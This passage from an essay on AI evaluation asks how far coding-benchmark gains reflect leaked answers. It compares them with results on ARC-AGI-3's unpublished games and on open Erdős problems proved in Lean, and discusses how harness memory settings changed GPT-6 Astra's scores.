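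The other four agents did less well. Kimi K2.5 scored within three points of Opus 4.6 on Verified but solved only about a ninth of the problems in unfamiliar languages. Familiar code may have inflated its Verified score. Verified's tasks may also be easy enough for all six agents that a harder test would separate them even without any inflation. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed both the language and the type of problem.

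### How much of the gain survives

For four pairs of Claude and GPT models, the newer model's gain on public tasks can be compared with its gain on new ones. The Multilingual results come from Cursor. Brackets show the change under closed conditions, where agents couldn't look up published fixes.

| Models | Change on public tasks | Change on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.2 points on Verified | +7.9 on SWE-rebench's January set |
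| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | +8.5 on Multilingual (+4.4) | +22.1 on TensorBench |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +6.4 on Multilingual (+1.6) | +4 on DeepSWE |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Slightly negative on Multilingual (also slightly negative) | +14 to +15 on DeepSWE, +20.1 on TensorBench |

In three of the four pairs, the newer model gained more on new tasks than on public ones. The exception is Opus 4.8, whose four-point gain on DeepSWE amounts to about five tasks and could be luck.

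Percentage-point gains on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because a model that already scores 76% has less room to improve than one that scores 43%. One way to adjust for this is to compare odds (passes divided by failures). From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the odds rose by a factor of 2.5 on TensorBench, and on Multilingual by a factor of 1.7 with published fixes available and 1.3 without them. The gain on TensorBench's new tasks is still the largest, although the two benchmarks test different kinds of work.

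Each of these pairs covers only a few months, whereas SWE-bench scores rose over years. DeepSWE allows an indirect comparison over a longer period. Haiku 4.5 solved none of its tasks, despite solving 73.3% of SWE-bench Verified, more than twice GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024. GPT-4o would therefore almost certainly have scored close to zero on DeepSWE too. If so, nearly all of GPT-5.5's 70% on DeepSWE is improvement since GPT-4o, on tasks whose answers nobody had published.

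That estimate depends on DeepSWE's tests being fair. If 43.5% of GPT-5.5's passes were wrong, its score would fall to about 40%, still a large improvement from zero. The estimate also doesn't separate better general skill from practice on similar tasks, since developers may have trained the newer models for this sort of long assignment.

The newest models are harder to assess because DeepSWE's answers were public before many of these models came out. evolutionID has kept its tasks private, so it could run Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on its 179 repository tasks and compare them with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The contest problems would no longer be suitable because newer models may have trained on them.

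## Results on tasks with no published answer

Even a new coding task has a reference solution that may leak, and it may belong to a project the model already knows.

An agent that could only memorize answers or look them up would fail tests that use unsolved mathematical problems, which have no known answers to leak, or unpublished games unlike anything on the web. An agent might still do well on these tests because it was trained on many similar games or problems, or because someone designed its harness around the test.

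### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of 135 simple computer games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, select a cell or undo its last move. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then plan its moves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

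The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It withholds 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 "fully private" games for its own competition. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, which limits how much an agent can gain by practising on the public games. But testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private games to its developer's servers, which the foundation acknowledges carries a small risk of leakage.

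Scores depend on efficiency. If a capable first-time human player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with h / a capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize compares models on the semi-private games using a basic interface that it now calls the Standard harness. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, according to an April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score at the time of 0.37%, for a Gemini model. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

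The harsh scoring formula doesn't explain why scores started so low. The foundation stops an agent after five times the typical human number of actions, so an agent that completes a level earns at least about 4% on it. To score 0.50%, Opus 4.6 must have failed at least seven-eighths of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, as they are in the benchmark.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

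ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games on the same day. The two setups differed in how much of its earlier work the model could retain.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each, the harness deleted the oldest part.

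The second harness, called Provider Adapter, uses the features that OpenAI built for long conversations. It keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
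| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 37-point gap between the best scores therefore reflects better memory, not a difference in the model's skill. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from better handling of the long record.

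A harness can also inflate scores by supplying strategies. In one of the foundation's early experiments, researchers designed a harness around three public games and then tried it on the others. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from zero to 97.1% but left its score on another at zero. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses like this but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter is general-purpose, so its 99.9% isn't a sign of tuning to the games.

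That score is still easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared it with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a gain of 54.9 points. With the memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in OpenAI's own test, and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones, a difference of 61.6 points.

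### Practice on similar games

Developers can train a model on imitations of the games even if the games themselves are withheld. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Those benchmarks used grids of numbers in which each number stood for a colour. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 such a grid without mentioning the benchmark or the colours, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, matching the benchmark's colour code. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of this material, though this doesn't show that it knew the answers.

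Opus 5 may have benefited from similar practice, since Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on these games, but by a far smaller margin than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre.

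Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. I think Ning's result is a good reason not to treat the whole jump to 30.2% as a gain in general reasoning, but it is not evidence that Opus 5 had memorized the answers. A model trained on similar games still has to work out the rules of a new one.

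The same question applies to Astra, because its published scores cover the public and semi-private games but not the fully private ones. ARC Prize will announce the results of its 2026 competition on December 4.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose some of the hardest and most interesting for a benchmark he built with Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

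Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

There was no published answer to compare a solution with, so the agent had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A program called Comparator then checked that the submission proved exactly the given statement without extra assumptions. It ran outside the agent's workspace, so the agent couldn't tamper with it. This check is much stricter than the tests in SWE-bench, because an incomplete proof fails. Mistakes could still come from a bug in Lean or a bad translation of the original problem into Lean. AI had translated 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom reviewed those himself.

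GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

### Could the proofs have existed already?

An "open" problem may have a proof that everyone has overlooked. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved before were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten. For the benchmark, he mostly chose problems that have received much attention in recent decades, so an overlooked proof is possible but unlikely. No proof of any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested.

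The solutions provide further evidence. One of the two, problem 74, is about colouring a network so that connected points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. They suspected that it could, however strictly "very close" was defined. Astra proved that three colours are always enough under a strict enough definition, whereas anyone relying on the published expectation would have tried to prove the opposite.

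Astra also solved both problems in every attempt, six for problem 74 and four for problem 126. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe the attempts contain three different arguments for each problem. A model reproducing a memorized proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

Astra may well have combined techniques from existing papers, as mathematicians also do. OpenAI may also have trained it on many solved problems, with Lean as an automatic grader, but if that training helped it solve problems the experts couldn't, it gained skill and wasn't just tuned to the solved problems.

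### A real ability with a low success rate

Two out of 68 is about 3%. If the 68 were a random sample of equally difficult problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.4% to 10%.

Astra made ten successful attempts at problems 74 and 126, each costing less than $300, while the other four models failed at both. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, even though there were few solutions and the setup varied between Astra's attempts. Astra could do something that slightly older models couldn't, and published answers can't explain the advantage because there were none.

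Bad luck on single attempts also doesn't fully explain the low rate. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and the additional attempts solved only three more problems. One was a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. Astra completed two to five attempts at each of another 56 problems and solved none of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

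The rate would probably be higher if the proofs didn't have to be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its ordinary written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 include solutions from anyone, with any budget, so this 25% is not comparable with the earlier success rate of 3%. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that announced solutions without a record of failures are "a numerator without a denominator". These proofs may enter the training data of later models, but Epoch can compare those models on the problems that were still open at their training cutoffs.

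### Does any of this apply to software?

A sceptic could accept these results but argue that fixing software is a different skill, and the scores partly support this. The blogger Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of SWE-bench Verified but scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra beat it by 62 points on those games but by only seven on DeepSWE. Progress on the games is a poor guide to the size of any improvement in coding, at least under a harness that removes much of the agent's memory.

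An agent that masters the games may still fail at long professional tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports on GDPx, a November test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with realistic tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, law and chip design. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and Astra scored 9.6%. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered both scores, and every model scored zero in law, so the totals are a weak measure of software skill.

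But the skills overlap. Writing a proof in Lean is a kind of programming. The agent works from a command line, draws on a library of existing code and corrects its errors until the checker accepts the result. Astra also wrote software to play some of the games when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. It wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

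How much the objection matters depends on what the sceptic is claiming. A single new proof in any field is enough to refute the claim that AI agents can only repeat answers they have seen. But results in games and mathematics cannot test whether leaked answers inflated scores on SWE-bench, because a model that can prove a new theorem may also have memorized a fix for Django.
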